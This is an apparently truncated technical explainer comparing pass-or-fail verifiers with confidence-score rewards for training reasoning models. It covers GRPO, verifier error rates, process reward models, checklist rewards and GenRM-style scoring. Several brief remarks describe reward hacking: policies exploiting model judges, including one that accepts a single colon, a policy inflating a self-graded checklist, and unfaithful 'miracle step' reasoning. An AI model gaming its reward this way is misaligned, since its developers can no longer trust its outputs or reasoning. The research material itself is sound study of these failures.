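# Verifier confidence scores as rewards for reasoning models, compared with pass-or-fail checking

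## What a verifier does, and where pass-or-fail checking falls short

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Its developers first train it to predict text from a very large corpus, then adjust it for particular tasks in a second phase called post-training. For reasoning, a main post-training method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, something scores the attempt, and the training program changes the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* that this method can do without step-by-step solutions written by people, which are prohibitively expensive to collect. It still needs some way to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

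A verifier is a program or model that judges whether a response is correct. Most verifiers return only pass or fail. Others return a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the response is correct. Which kind a developer should build depends largely on how well pass-or-fail checking works.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, and the text it writes, including its reasoning steps and final answer, is called the reasoning trace. In each training step, the policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch. The responses differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. The verifier then checks each response, usually against a reference answer (the known correct answer, or answer key), and gives it a binary reward of 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails.

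A reward alone does not tell the training program what to do, since a 1 on an easy problem means less than a 1 on a hard one. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the method behind many open reasoning models, deals with this by comparing each response with the others to the same prompt. For response i, with reward rᵢ, it computes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / (s + ε)

Here m is the mean reward of the group, s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely; the size of the advantage sets how hard the push is. (A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by s.)

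A prompt might ask for the probability of exactly one head in two tosses of a fair coin, with a reference answer of 1/2. The policy generates four responses, which end in "1/2", "0.5", "1/4" and "3/4". A perfect verifier gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the two correct responses more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, with equal weight on each.

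If the verifier only compares strings of characters, "0.5" does not match "1/2". The rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The advantages are now about +1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for each of the others. This one mistaken verdict changes all four updates. The training program now pushes the correct "0.5" down as hard as "1/4" and "3/4", and pushes "1/2" up harder than before.

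The loop requires many verdicts. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model on 32 prompts per step, with eight responses per prompt. A short run of 100 steps produced 25,600 responses. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports an estimated 199,662 calls to its checker in one initial experiment. No human could mark work at that rate, so the verifier has to be automatic and use fairly little compute.

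### Kinds of verifier

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, groups verifiers by what they compare a response with. Answer checkers extract the final answer from the response, convert it to a standard form and test whether it equals the reference. The test may be a string rule, a numeric tolerance or a symbolic comparison like those a computer algebra system makes. These checkers suit mathematics problems with short answers.

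Execution-based checkers run the response instead of reading it. If the response is a program, the checker runs it against unit tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs. If it is a formal proof, a proof checker such as Lean checks it mechanically and accepts it only if every step follows.

The remaining verifiers are language models that act as judges. Some are general models prompted to judge, and others are trained specifically for it. An outcome reward model judges the final result, while a process reward model scores each step of the trace. A language model can judge an essay or an informal proof, where no rule or test exists. It can also recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, but it sometimes misjudges what it reads.

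A program that checks responses can return more than pass or fail. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* used Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that code meets its specification, and gave partial credit to code that built but did not pass verification. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), which concerns low-level code for graphics processors, counts both binary and continuous feedback as rule-based reward. Partial credit like that given to the Dafny code measures how far a response got, whereas a confidence score measures how likely the response is to be right.

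### False positives and false negatives

A verifier can accept a wrong response, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Many studies also report precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. A recall of 0.9 therefore means a false negative rate of 10%.

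What counts as a verifier error depends on what the designer meant to reward. If a response reaches the correct final answer despite a mistake in its reasoning, a score of 1 is right when the aim is only a correct answer, but a false positive when the aim is sound reasoning. A verifier that checks only the final answer can't detect such false positives.

Rule-based answer checkers rarely accept wrong answers but quite often reject correct ones. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, rules for mathematics have a precision of at least 0.99 but an average recall of only 0.86 to 0.93, so they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general-science questions, where the wording of answers varies more, recall drops to between 0.35 and 0.58, so the rules reject roughly half of the correct answers.

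Much of this depends on how the verifier is configured. One audit rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers. The most lenient configuration accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest accepted 53.8%. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of them. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on inputs it was supposed to handle. The audit also found that one rule-based checker gave false positives, accepting answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

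These figures suggest that an answer a mathematics rule marks "correct" is almost certainly right. Its "wrong" verdicts are much less reliable. Another audit, which covered 226,000 rejected responses, found that 38.5% of them were right. A binary reward doesn't record this difference in reliability, so a confident rejection and a failure to parse the notation both receive 0.

Tests for code tend to err the other way, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. On MBPP, a similar set, 15.3% of a base model's programs passed the original tests but failed an extended suite. Inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong, so the extended suite had also rejected some correct programs. Proof checkers are stricter,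 but Lean certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem. An audit of five proof benchmarks found many statements that did not capture the intended problem, as well as statements that could not be proved.

The answer key can also be wrong, so a verifier can give the wrong reward even when it correctly compares an answer with the key. Gupta and Joshi report bad references for 11% of HumanEval solutions and wrong labels for about 20% of PRM800K, a data set of step-by-step judgements on mathematics solutions.

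How much harm does this do? If errors strike at random, so that they depend only on whether the response is correct, there is a simple formula for the loss of signal. Write ρ⁺ for the false positive rate and ρ⁻ for the false negative rate. A wrong response then earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻, so the average gap between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

J is 1 minus the false positive and false negative rates, so a perfect verifier has a J of 1. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes whatever reward right and wrong responses have in common, and verifier errors multiply the remaining signal by J. (Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, rescales it again.) On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one study measured a rule-based verifier with no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so its J was about 0.90. A language model judging the same benchmark had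 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so its J was about 0.50. If J is zero, the verdicts carry no information about which responses are right, and if it is negative, training pushes the policy toward wrong answers.

By this measure, the false negatives of rules for checking mathematics answers do limited harm. In one experiment, the trained model scored 51.82 with an ordinary rule as the reward and 54.46 when researchers corrected the false negatives. False positives do more harm than false negatives at equal J, at least in the code-generation experiments that compared them. They can be much more harmful when they are not random, because a policy may learn to produce whatever triggers them.

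### Groups in which every verdict is the same

Even a pass-or-fail verifier that never errs provides no training signal when every response to a problem gets the same reward. Suppose all four responses to the coin problem are wrong. The rewards are all 0, so their mean is 0 and every advantage is 0. The computation used to generate the four responses is wasted. The same happens when all four are right, because each reward of 1 equals the mean.

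How often this happens depends on the policy's success rate. If each response to a problem is right with probability p, independently of the others, all G responses in a group get the same verdict with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight responses, that probability is less than 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time, 66% for one it solves one time in twenty, and 92% for one it solves one time in a hundred. The formula is symmetric, so a problem the policy gets right 95% of the time is also wasted in 66% of groups. The policy therefore learns most from the binary reward on problems of middling difficulty, and little on the hardest ones, where there is the most to learn.

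False negatives can add to the waste. A policy tends to write its answers in a consistent style, so a rule that wrongly rejects one response may well reject others in the same group. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between rule failures within groups of eight, though some of it may only reflect how hard the prompt was. In the extreme case, every response in a group is correct but the rule rejects them all for their notation, so the group gets the same rewards as one with no correct answers.

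One common remedy is to discard such groups, as DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does. This keeps them from diluting the batch, but the model still learns nothing from the hard problems. A graded reward could in principle rank eight failed attempts against one another, which is one reason Agnihotri and Kapoor give for wanting one.

### From ranking to rules, and back to model judges

Graded judging is older than the training recipe described above. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier to estimate the probability that a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem was correct. They had the generating model write many solutions, then used the verifier's scores to choose one. For this purpose, the score only has to rank the right solution near the top.

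Reinforcement learning then turned to programmatic checks. The Tülu 3 post-training recipe called this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model released in January 2025, made it popular. Agnihotri and Kapoor recount that DeepSeek-R1's developers kept neural reward models out of the reasoning rewards because of their cost and because policies learn to exploit them. Exploitation remains a concern, since GRPO reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, and some language-model judges accept a response that consists of a single colon. A rule that rejects one correct answer in ten is safer to train against than such a judge.

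Rule-based checks need a reference answer, and much of what people want from a model, such as an informal proof, advice, or a well-made report, has none. Even where references exist, string matching is a crude check outside mathematics. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reports that using trained model judges as the reward in general-domain reinforcement learning raised downstream performance by 14.1% over typical string-matching verifiers.

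Large developers have since brought model judges back for tasks that rules cannot cover. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek still uses simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the company has replaced the conventional reward model, which is trained on human preferences and outputs a single number, with a generative reward model that evaluates each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The policy itself serves as the reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. The company reports that this approach needs only a small set of human annotations. Because the same network writes and judges the responses, it is unclear how well it can detect the errors it tends to make.

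Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has moved in a similar direction. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a joint reinforcement learning stage in which the model learns from real and synthetic environments. Agnihotri and Kapoor add that part of the reward comes from the model itself, which critiques pairs of responses using a rubric. *Kimi K3* (2026) extends reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that its judge writes a rubric, then ranks the candidate responses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. But Schmid, in *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL*, finds that all three teams rely on outcomes a program can check and use generative reward models only in exceptional cases, such as open-ended tasks and style.

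Model judges are in use again, but they often still return only pass-or-fail verdicts. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has a model check each advanced mathematical proof eight times in parallel and accepts the proof only if it passes every check. This strictness is useful because flaws in hard proofs are subtle and a single check can easily miss one. But it also means that a proof that passes seven checks is rejected just like one that passes none. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated, that is, whether they match how often the judge is right.

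## Deciding what the number should mean

Whether a judge's scores are calibrated depends on which event's probability they are meant to estimate. Several quantities fit on a scale from 0 to 1, and researchers call most of them scores or soft rewards (graded scores used without rounding to 0 or 1). Some are probabilities of different events, and others are not probabilities. A developer who picks the wrong one can end up with a verifier that accurately measures something training did not need.

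### The probability that an answer is right

The simplest option is for the score to represent the probability that the final answer matches the reference answer. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) built such a verifier for exam questions in mathematics and in subjects like medicine, law and economics. The reference answers are free text, and those for the high-school mathematics problems average 53.9 words. The verifier is a language model that receives the question, the reference and the last non-empty line of the response, and outputs 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. The binary reward is that output, and the soft reward is in effect the probability the model assigns to outputting 1. Since the verifier doesn't have to solve the problem, it mostly compares two pieces of text, and different models tend to agree on the result.

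The same experiments include a "soft" reward computed without a model, the share of words that the response and the reference have in common. This score also lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't a probability.

Without a reference answer, a verifier can still estimate the probability that the final answer is correct. *V₁* (2026) prompts a model to rate a solution from 1 to 10, where 10 means "certainly correct", 5 means "uncertain/borderline" and 1 means "certainly incorrect". The model may use the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer, but it may not give credit for good method. This is harder than matching an answer to a reference, and Su and colleagues compare it to finding the first mistake in a response. A middling score usually points to ambiguous wording when there is a reference, but without one it may only show that the problem is too hard for the verifier.

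### The chance that an unfinished trace will succeed

Process reward models score each step of a trace, but *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers use the name for two different things. Some of these models estimate whether a step is correct. Others estimate whether the trace, continued from that step, will end in a correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define this success probability for a question q and the steps x₁ to xₜ written so far:

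p = Pr(the model eventually gives a correct answer | q, x₁, …, xₜ)

Developers can't directly observe p, the probability that a continuation from step t ends correctly, so they estimate it by sampling. A model finishes the trace K times from step t, and a program checks each final answer against the reference. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways to turn the results into a label for the step. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that end correctly. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. If three of eight continuations are right, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Eight samples give only a rough estimate of p, with a standard error of up to 0.18.

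These labels depend on the model that wrote the continuations as well as on the step, though developers often use them as if they measured whether the step is correct. A capable model can recover from a wrong step, and a weak one can fail even when the step is right. *SCAN* (2025) explains that a process reward model trained on such labels learns the potential of the "completer", the model that wrote the continuations. Park and colleagues note that a process reward model has no information about which model will continue the trace. They found that process reward models often overestimate the chance of success, particularly for weaker policies and harder problems.

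Zhang, Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of this confusion in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They trained process reward models on labels from three sources and tested them on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution. They report average F1 scores, which combine accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions. The model trained on 860,000 samples with continuation labels scored 40.1. The score was 46.5 when a language model labelled the same data step by step, and 56.5 with about 264,000 human-labelled samples. The order reversed when the task was to pick the best of eight solutions, judged by final answer, but the gaps were small, with 65.9 for continuation labels, 65.3 for language model labels and 64.9 for human labels. Continuation labels are therefore reasonable for predicting success but poor for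 locating errors.

The two meanings also require different ways of combining step scores. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, multiplying them gives a sensible score for the whole trace. A probability of eventual success already accounts for the remaining steps, so multiplying makes the trace's score too low. If that probability is 0.9 after each of three steps, the trace has a 0.9 chance of success at the end, but the product is 0.73. For models trained on continuation labels, Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked better than the product or the minimum.

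### Partial credit and preference

Partial credit measures how much of a response is right. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) introduces Soft-RLVR, which computes partial credit from a checklist. Before training, a language model breaks each prompt into yes-or-no requirements. During training, another model judges each response against every requirement, and the reward is the share it marks as met. One of the paper's example prompts asks for two mystery books in a numbered list, with an author and a reason for each, and "Happy reading!" at the end. A response that does everything except name the authors meets four of the five requirements and earns 0.8, while one that only states a preference for science fiction earns 0.

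A grade on a written scale also gives partial credit. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that reads an entire mathematical proof without a reference solution, lists the problems it finds, and then grades the proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap gets 0.

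A preference score comes from comparisons. The reward model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better, and its scores s are meant to satisfy

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Only the difference between two preference scores matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences. A developer can use the same function to convert a single score to a number between 0 and 1, but the result isn't a probability of correctness, because the scores' zero point is arbitrary. Preferring one response to another also doesn't establish that either is correct, since both may be wrong or both right.

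Preference scores can be a poor guide to correctness even when they are used only to rank answers. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results on RewardMATH, a test in which a model has to pick the one correct solution out of ten. The paper lists ten outcome reward models, a type that generally learns from pairs of answers. Four of them scored below the 10% expected from random picking, and the best scored 37.27%.

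### Half right, or right half the time

A score of 0.5 can mean that half of the response is right. The middle grade in DeepSeekMath-V2 is of this kind, given when the proof mostly works but the verifier has found something missing. A score of 0.5 can also mean that the response is as likely to be right as wrong, which is what the middle rating means in *V₁*.

The next step depends on whether the score reflects an uncertain verdict or an incomplete proof. An uncertain verdict is a reason to check again, with more samples, a stronger verifier or a human expert, because the answer is either right or wrong. An incomplete proof needs repair, and more checking won't fix it.

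Calibrated probabilities and partial-credit scores also behave differently as rewards. If 0.5 is a calibrated probability, half of the responses with that score are correct, so a reward of 0.5 equals the average reward they would get from a perfect pass-or-fail verifier. If 0.5 is partial credit, a perfect verifier that accepts only complete answers would give every one of those responses 0. The graded reward then changes what the policy learns to do. The developer may want this, but it should be a deliberate choice.

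Shao and colleagues mostly separate quality from confidence, using the grade for quality and repeated checking for confidence. In their most intensive search, a proof had to pass all 64 verification attempts before they treated it as very probably correct. When they label new proofs automatically, a proof gets a low grade only if enough separate analyses report real problems, and a 1 only if no analysis finds a real problem. The pipeline discards the cases in between or sends them to experts instead of grading them 0.5.

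A score can still mean either that a proof has a minor flaw or that its correctness is uncertain. The same search ranks proofs by their average grade over 64 analyses. An average of 0.5 can come from 64 grades of 0.5, where every analysis finds a small flaw, or from 32 ones and 32 zeros, where the analyses are split on whether the proof works at all. The verifier's training can also mix the two meanings. Its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's grade and s is the expert's. If a proof has a 40% chance of deserving 1, a 20% chance of deserving 0.5 and a 40% chance of deserving 0, a grade of 0.5 earns 0.6 on average, while a grade of 1 or 0 earns 0.5. The verifier is therefore rewarded for hedging with 0.5, even though the rubric reserves that grade for minor errors.

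Partial credit can also be converted into a pass-or-fail verdict. The grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a scale from 0 to 7, on which 3 or 4 means partial progress, but tells the model to call a proof correct only if it would score 6 or 7. A proof worth 5 is therefore marked incorrect, just like a proof worth 0. A developer could still attach a confidence score to that verdict, defined as the probability that the proof deserves at least a 6.

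### What a checklist gains and what it costs

The case for partial credit in Soft-RLVR is partly that it reduces noise. A single yes-or-no judgment of a whole response has a variance of up to 1/4. If a judge makes K separate judgments, one per checklist item, and their errors are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), or 0.05 for the five-item book list. In practice the reduction is smaller, because a judge that misreads a response may get several items wrong together.

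The cost is that incomplete responses earn a reward. Dash and colleagues take strict success as the ideal, so a response should earn 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They call the difference between partial credit and strict success the relaxation gap, Δ. It is 0 for a complete response and 0.8 for the book list without authors. They then work out when a checklist is guaranteed to bring the training update at least as close to the ideal one, in mean squared error, as a single judgment would. For complete responses, it is enough that the judge recognises a met requirement at least as reliably as it recognises a complete response. For incomplete ones, the condition is

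(f′ + J′Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ f

Here f is the whole-response judge's false positive rate, and f′ and J′ are the false positive rate and the signal measure J for single items. Suppose both item-level error rates are 10%, so that J′ is 0.8. For the book list without authors, the left side is about 0.60, so the guarantee holds only if the whole-response judge wrongly accepts at least 60% of such responses. For a response that meets only one of the five requirements, Δ is 0.2 and the threshold drops to about 12%. Partial credit is therefore harder to justify the closer a response is to complete.

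Experiments by Dash and colleagues fit this analysis. They trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, and tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. The model scored 73.9% before this training. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, the checklist reward raised the score to 84.2%, and a single judgment of the whole response raised it to 80.8%. With a 120-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 85.0% and 85.6%, respectively. Each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the two methods are level with the larger judge, and the checklist's advantage with the smaller one is suggestive but not certain. Training on the exact program checks raised the score to 88.9%.

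The checklist itself mattered more than the size of the judge. With the 20-billion-parameter judge held fixed, and scores taken after 200 training steps, checklists written by the starting model led to 75.1%, checklists by the stronger DeepSeek R1 to 82.4%, and the true list of requirements to 85.9%. An accurate judge can't reward a requirement that the checklist omits. Equal weighting is another limitation, because a missing author's name costs as much as a missing "Happy reading!" (When the policy grades its own checklist, it can also raise its reward simply by approving more items.)

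### A right answer through a wrong step

The different quantities come apart most clearly when a response reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Take the coin problem again (exactly one head in two tosses), and suppose a policy writes this trace:

1. Each toss lands heads with probability 1/2.
2. We need only one head, so we can ignore the other toss.
3. The answer is 1/2.

The answer is correct, but step 2 is wrong because the other toss must land tails. The same reasoning would give 1/2 for exactly one head in three tosses, but the true value is 3/8. The checklist row below uses three example items: the response gives the chance of heads on one toss, accounts for both tosses, and states the right answer.

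| Quantity | What the verifier reads | Value for this trace |
|---|---|---|
| Binary answer check | Final answer and reference | 1 |
| Probability of matching the reference | Question, reference and last line | Near 1 |
| Probability that the final answer is correct, without a reference | Question and whole response | Near 1, if the verifier can solve the problem |
| Chance of success after step 2 | Question and steps 1–2 | Near 1 |
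| Probability that step 2 is correct | Question and steps 1–2 | Near 0 |
| Share of checklist items met | Whole response, once per item | 2/3 |
| Proof grade on the DeepSeekMath-V2 scale | Whole response | 0 |
| Preference score | Whole response | No fixed value, but lower than for a sound solution |

The chance of success stays high after the wrong step because a model reaches 1/2 whether it builds on that step or corrects the mistake and counts the outcomes properly. The continuation label therefore marks step 2 as good. A better model or better calibration won't help a verifier that reads only the last line. The one advantage of such a verifier is that persuasive but wrong reasoning can't influence it.

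Such traces are common, but how much they matter depends on what counts as an error. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied documents, found that 49.5% of traces with at least one step unfaithful to the source still reached the correct answer. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models examined one model's solutions to competition problems and flagged an average of 0.99 defects per trace when the answer was correct, 0.17 of them fatal, and 4.86 when it was wrong, 2.31 of them fatal. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that only two of 24 traces with a right answer and a reasoning error lacked a valid argument for the answer. In the other 22, the errors were repaired by the model, concerned side claims or did not affect the conclusion.

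Reinforcement learning on final answers does little to discourage the serious cases. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorted them into six types, including "miracle steps", where a model makes a crucial step or reaches the answer with no intelligible connection to what came before. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks with answer-based rewards. After training, the answer depended less on the written reasoning on 19 tasks, and on 17 the reasoning was less adequate for another model to work out the answer. Adding rewards for these two properties improved both without lowering accuracy.

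A verifier that receives every step may still base its score on only a few of them. Zhang and colleagues tested process reward models on solutions that reached the right answer through wrong steps, and every open model except their own caught fewer than half of the errors on average. Four of the models gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of responses, which suggests that they were largely grading the answer. A proof verifier can also give a flawed proof the correct grade based on flaws that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real, and made its assessment part of the verifier's reward.

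### The policy's own probability as a reward

Some methods do without a verifier and use a probability that the policy already computes. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, so it can also score text it did not write. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use this in a method called VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning z for a question x. The program then inserts the reference answer y* in place of the policy's own answer and computes the reward

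R = π(y* | x, z)

which is the probability that the policy would write exactly y* after that reasoning. If y* is the only string that counts as correct, R equals the average binary reward the policy would earn by writing many answers after the same reasoning. It thus has the same expected value as an exact-match check, with less random variation.

R measures the policy rather than a response, even though it looks like a confidence score. No verifier assesses the answer the policy would have given, and the same reasoning gets a different reward if the policy changes. In one sense R is perfectly calibrated, since a policy sampling from its own probabilities writes y* with exactly that frequency. But R is the probability of writing that exact string, which can be lower than the probability of being right. Suppose that after some reasoning about the coin problem the policy would write "0.5" with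 probability 0.6 and "1/2" with probability 0.3. If the reference is "1/2", R is 0.3, although the policy would be right 90% of the time. Gupta and Joshi read VeriFree as trading the false positives of model judges for the false negatives of exact matching.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) softens this by averaging the probabilities of the reference's tokens instead of multiplying them. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and a slight change of context raises the first to 0.05, the product grows fivefold while the average moves only from 0.54 to 0.55. The average is steadier, but it is not the probability of any event. In this example it starts at 0.54, although the policy would write that first sequence less than 1% of the time. RLPR then subtracts the score that the reference gets with no reasoning and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The reward therefore reflects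 how much the reasoning raised the score, so a question the policy could already answer without reasoning gets almost no reward.

The signal can still rank responses well. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on general questions in which RLPR's probability reward scored a right response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model verifier and 61% for a rule. But Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *DARL* that such rewards make policies overfit to the phrasing of the reference answer, which hurts most in tasks like writing, where many answers are good. Their method also rewards limited departures from the reference, and it beat RLPR by an average of 9.5 points on seven benchmarks of logic, code and writing, but by only 1.3 points on six reasoning benchmarks.

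Confidence-as-a-Reward, proposed by Du and colleagues, resembles these but needs no reference answer to compute a score. It scores a solution by the average probability a model assigns to the solution's final answer. On RewardMATH, a 7-billion-parameter model picked the correct solution 27.1% of the time this way, compared with 16.6% when the researchers asked it whether each solution was correct and used the probability of "Yes" or "No". Across eight models, the method worked better for those that were better at mathematics, with a correlation of 0.83. This is to be expected because, without an outside check, an error the model makes confidently gets a high score. When Du and colleagues used these scores for training, however, they still used reference answers to separate right solutions from wrong ones.

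## Reading a score out of a language model

Once a developer has decided what the score should estimate, the verifier still has to produce a number. A language model offers several places to find one. At each position in a text, the model computes a number called a logit, z, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ/γ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/γ)

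The developer sets the temperature, γ. A value of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, a higher value makes them more even, and a value near 0 puts almost all the probability on the most likely token. Changing the temperature therefore changes any score that depends on these probabilities.

Scoring methods differ in the computing resources they need mainly because a language model reads text more efficiently than it writes it. The model can process a whole prompt and compute the probabilities for the next token in one forward pass, a single run through its network, but it needs another pass for every token it writes.

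### The probability of "Yes"

The simplest readout asks the verifier whether the answer is correct and takes the probability of the token "Yes". Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, introduced this as GenRM. They fine-tuned a language model on right and wrong solutions, each followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and the proper reply. For a problem x and a solution y, the score is

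s = p("Yes" | x, y, question)

GenRM uses this probability as it stands. After training on one-word replies, a model should leave little probability for other tokens, but a model without such training may put some on "The" or on a formatting mark. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, therefore divide by the total for the two verdicts:

s = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Here P(Yes) is the total probability of all the tokens that express a yes, such as "Yes" and "YES", and P(No) is the same total for a no. A verifier that outputs only the more likely word turns scores of 0.51 and 0.99 into the same pass.

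*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) uses a similar formula to measure a different quantity, the model's confidence in its own verdict, whether that verdict is "Correct" or "Incorrect". The model writes one of those words, and the score is that word's probability divided by the total probability of the five most likely tokens. If the model writes "Incorrect" with a score of 0.95, the solution is probably wrong, so a developer who used 0.95 as the reward would reinforce a likely mistake.

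Reading the score takes one forward pass and no text generation. The most common problem is saturation, where nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a robotics reward that uses the probability of "True" to judge a robot's progress on a task. The probability reached 1.0 almost immediately, so it could no longer distinguish a robot that was progressing from one that was about to fail. A one-token verdict also prevents the verifier from working through the problem before answering, which matters when finding the error takes several steps.

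### Averaging over written critiques

A second version of GenRM writes a critique of the solution before it answers "Yes" or "No". To get training examples, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues gave Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, a reference solution to use when writing critiques, and kept the critiques that reached the right verdict. When the model wrote critiques without the reference solution, many that passed this filter were still poor, because a random guess is right half the time. The trained verifier does not need a reference solution.

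Critiques can catch errors that a single pass misses. In one of the paper's examples, two streaming services cost $10 each with a 20% discount for taking both, and the solution gives the total as $8 instead of $16. A verifier trained to output a number directly scored this solution 0.999, while the critique-writing verifier scored it 0.0015.

However, a single critique makes a poor graded score. Once the critique contains a sentence like "step 3 is incorrect", almost the only consistent ending is "No", so the probability of "Yes" drops to nearly 0. This happens even if the verifier could just as easily have written a critique that approved step 3. The uncertainty now lies in which critique the verifier happens to write:

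p(Yes | x, y) = Σᵥ p(v | x, y) × p(Yes | x, y, v)

The sum runs over every critique v that the verifier might write. No one can compute it in full, so the verifier samples K critiques and averages their scores:

s = (1/K) Σᵢ p(Yes | x, y, vᵢ)

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much writing an explanation first narrows the spread of a model's probabilities for the final rating token. They had GPT-4o rate responses from 1 to 9 and computed the standard deviation of its probability distribution over the nine ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with one marked as better, the standard deviation averaged 0.103 when the model gave its rating immediately and 0.039 when it wrote an explanation first.

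Averaging restores the gradation in GenRM's scores. In the paper's examples, two wrong solutions scored 0.438 and 0.2498 with 32 critiques each. If each critique yields a score close to 0 or 1, those averages correspond to about 14 and 8 approvals out of 32. With only 32 near-binary votes, a score around 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09.

Evidence is mixed on whether a judge should write an explanation before giving a score. Using GenRM's critiques to choose among solutions to grade-school mathematics problems raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. But Wang and colleagues found that judges scored responses more accurately without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. Three of their four judges were general models without special training as evaluators. Each judge wrote only one explanation per judgment, and mostly had to predict which response people would prefer.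 GenRM was trained to look for mathematical errors, and it averaged its scores over many critiques. Writing an explanation first seems to help when there is a definite error to find and the verifier can write several critiques.

Agnihotri and Kapoor estimate that sampling 8 to 32 critiques per answer would require generating 10 to 100 times as much text as their own single-pass judge does. On grade-school problems, GenRM did better with just two sampled critiques than with its single most likely one, so a developer may not need all 32. Sampling more critiques doesn't correct errors they share, though, so if most of them misread the problem in the same way, the average score will be wrong but confident.

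### The expected value over many score tokens

A verifier can also choose from a longer scale than "Yes" and "No". The program then multiplies the value of each level by its probability and adds up the results. If the levels are tokens v₁ to v_G and φ gives the value of each, one evaluation yields

s = Σ_g p(v_g | x, y) × φ(v_g)

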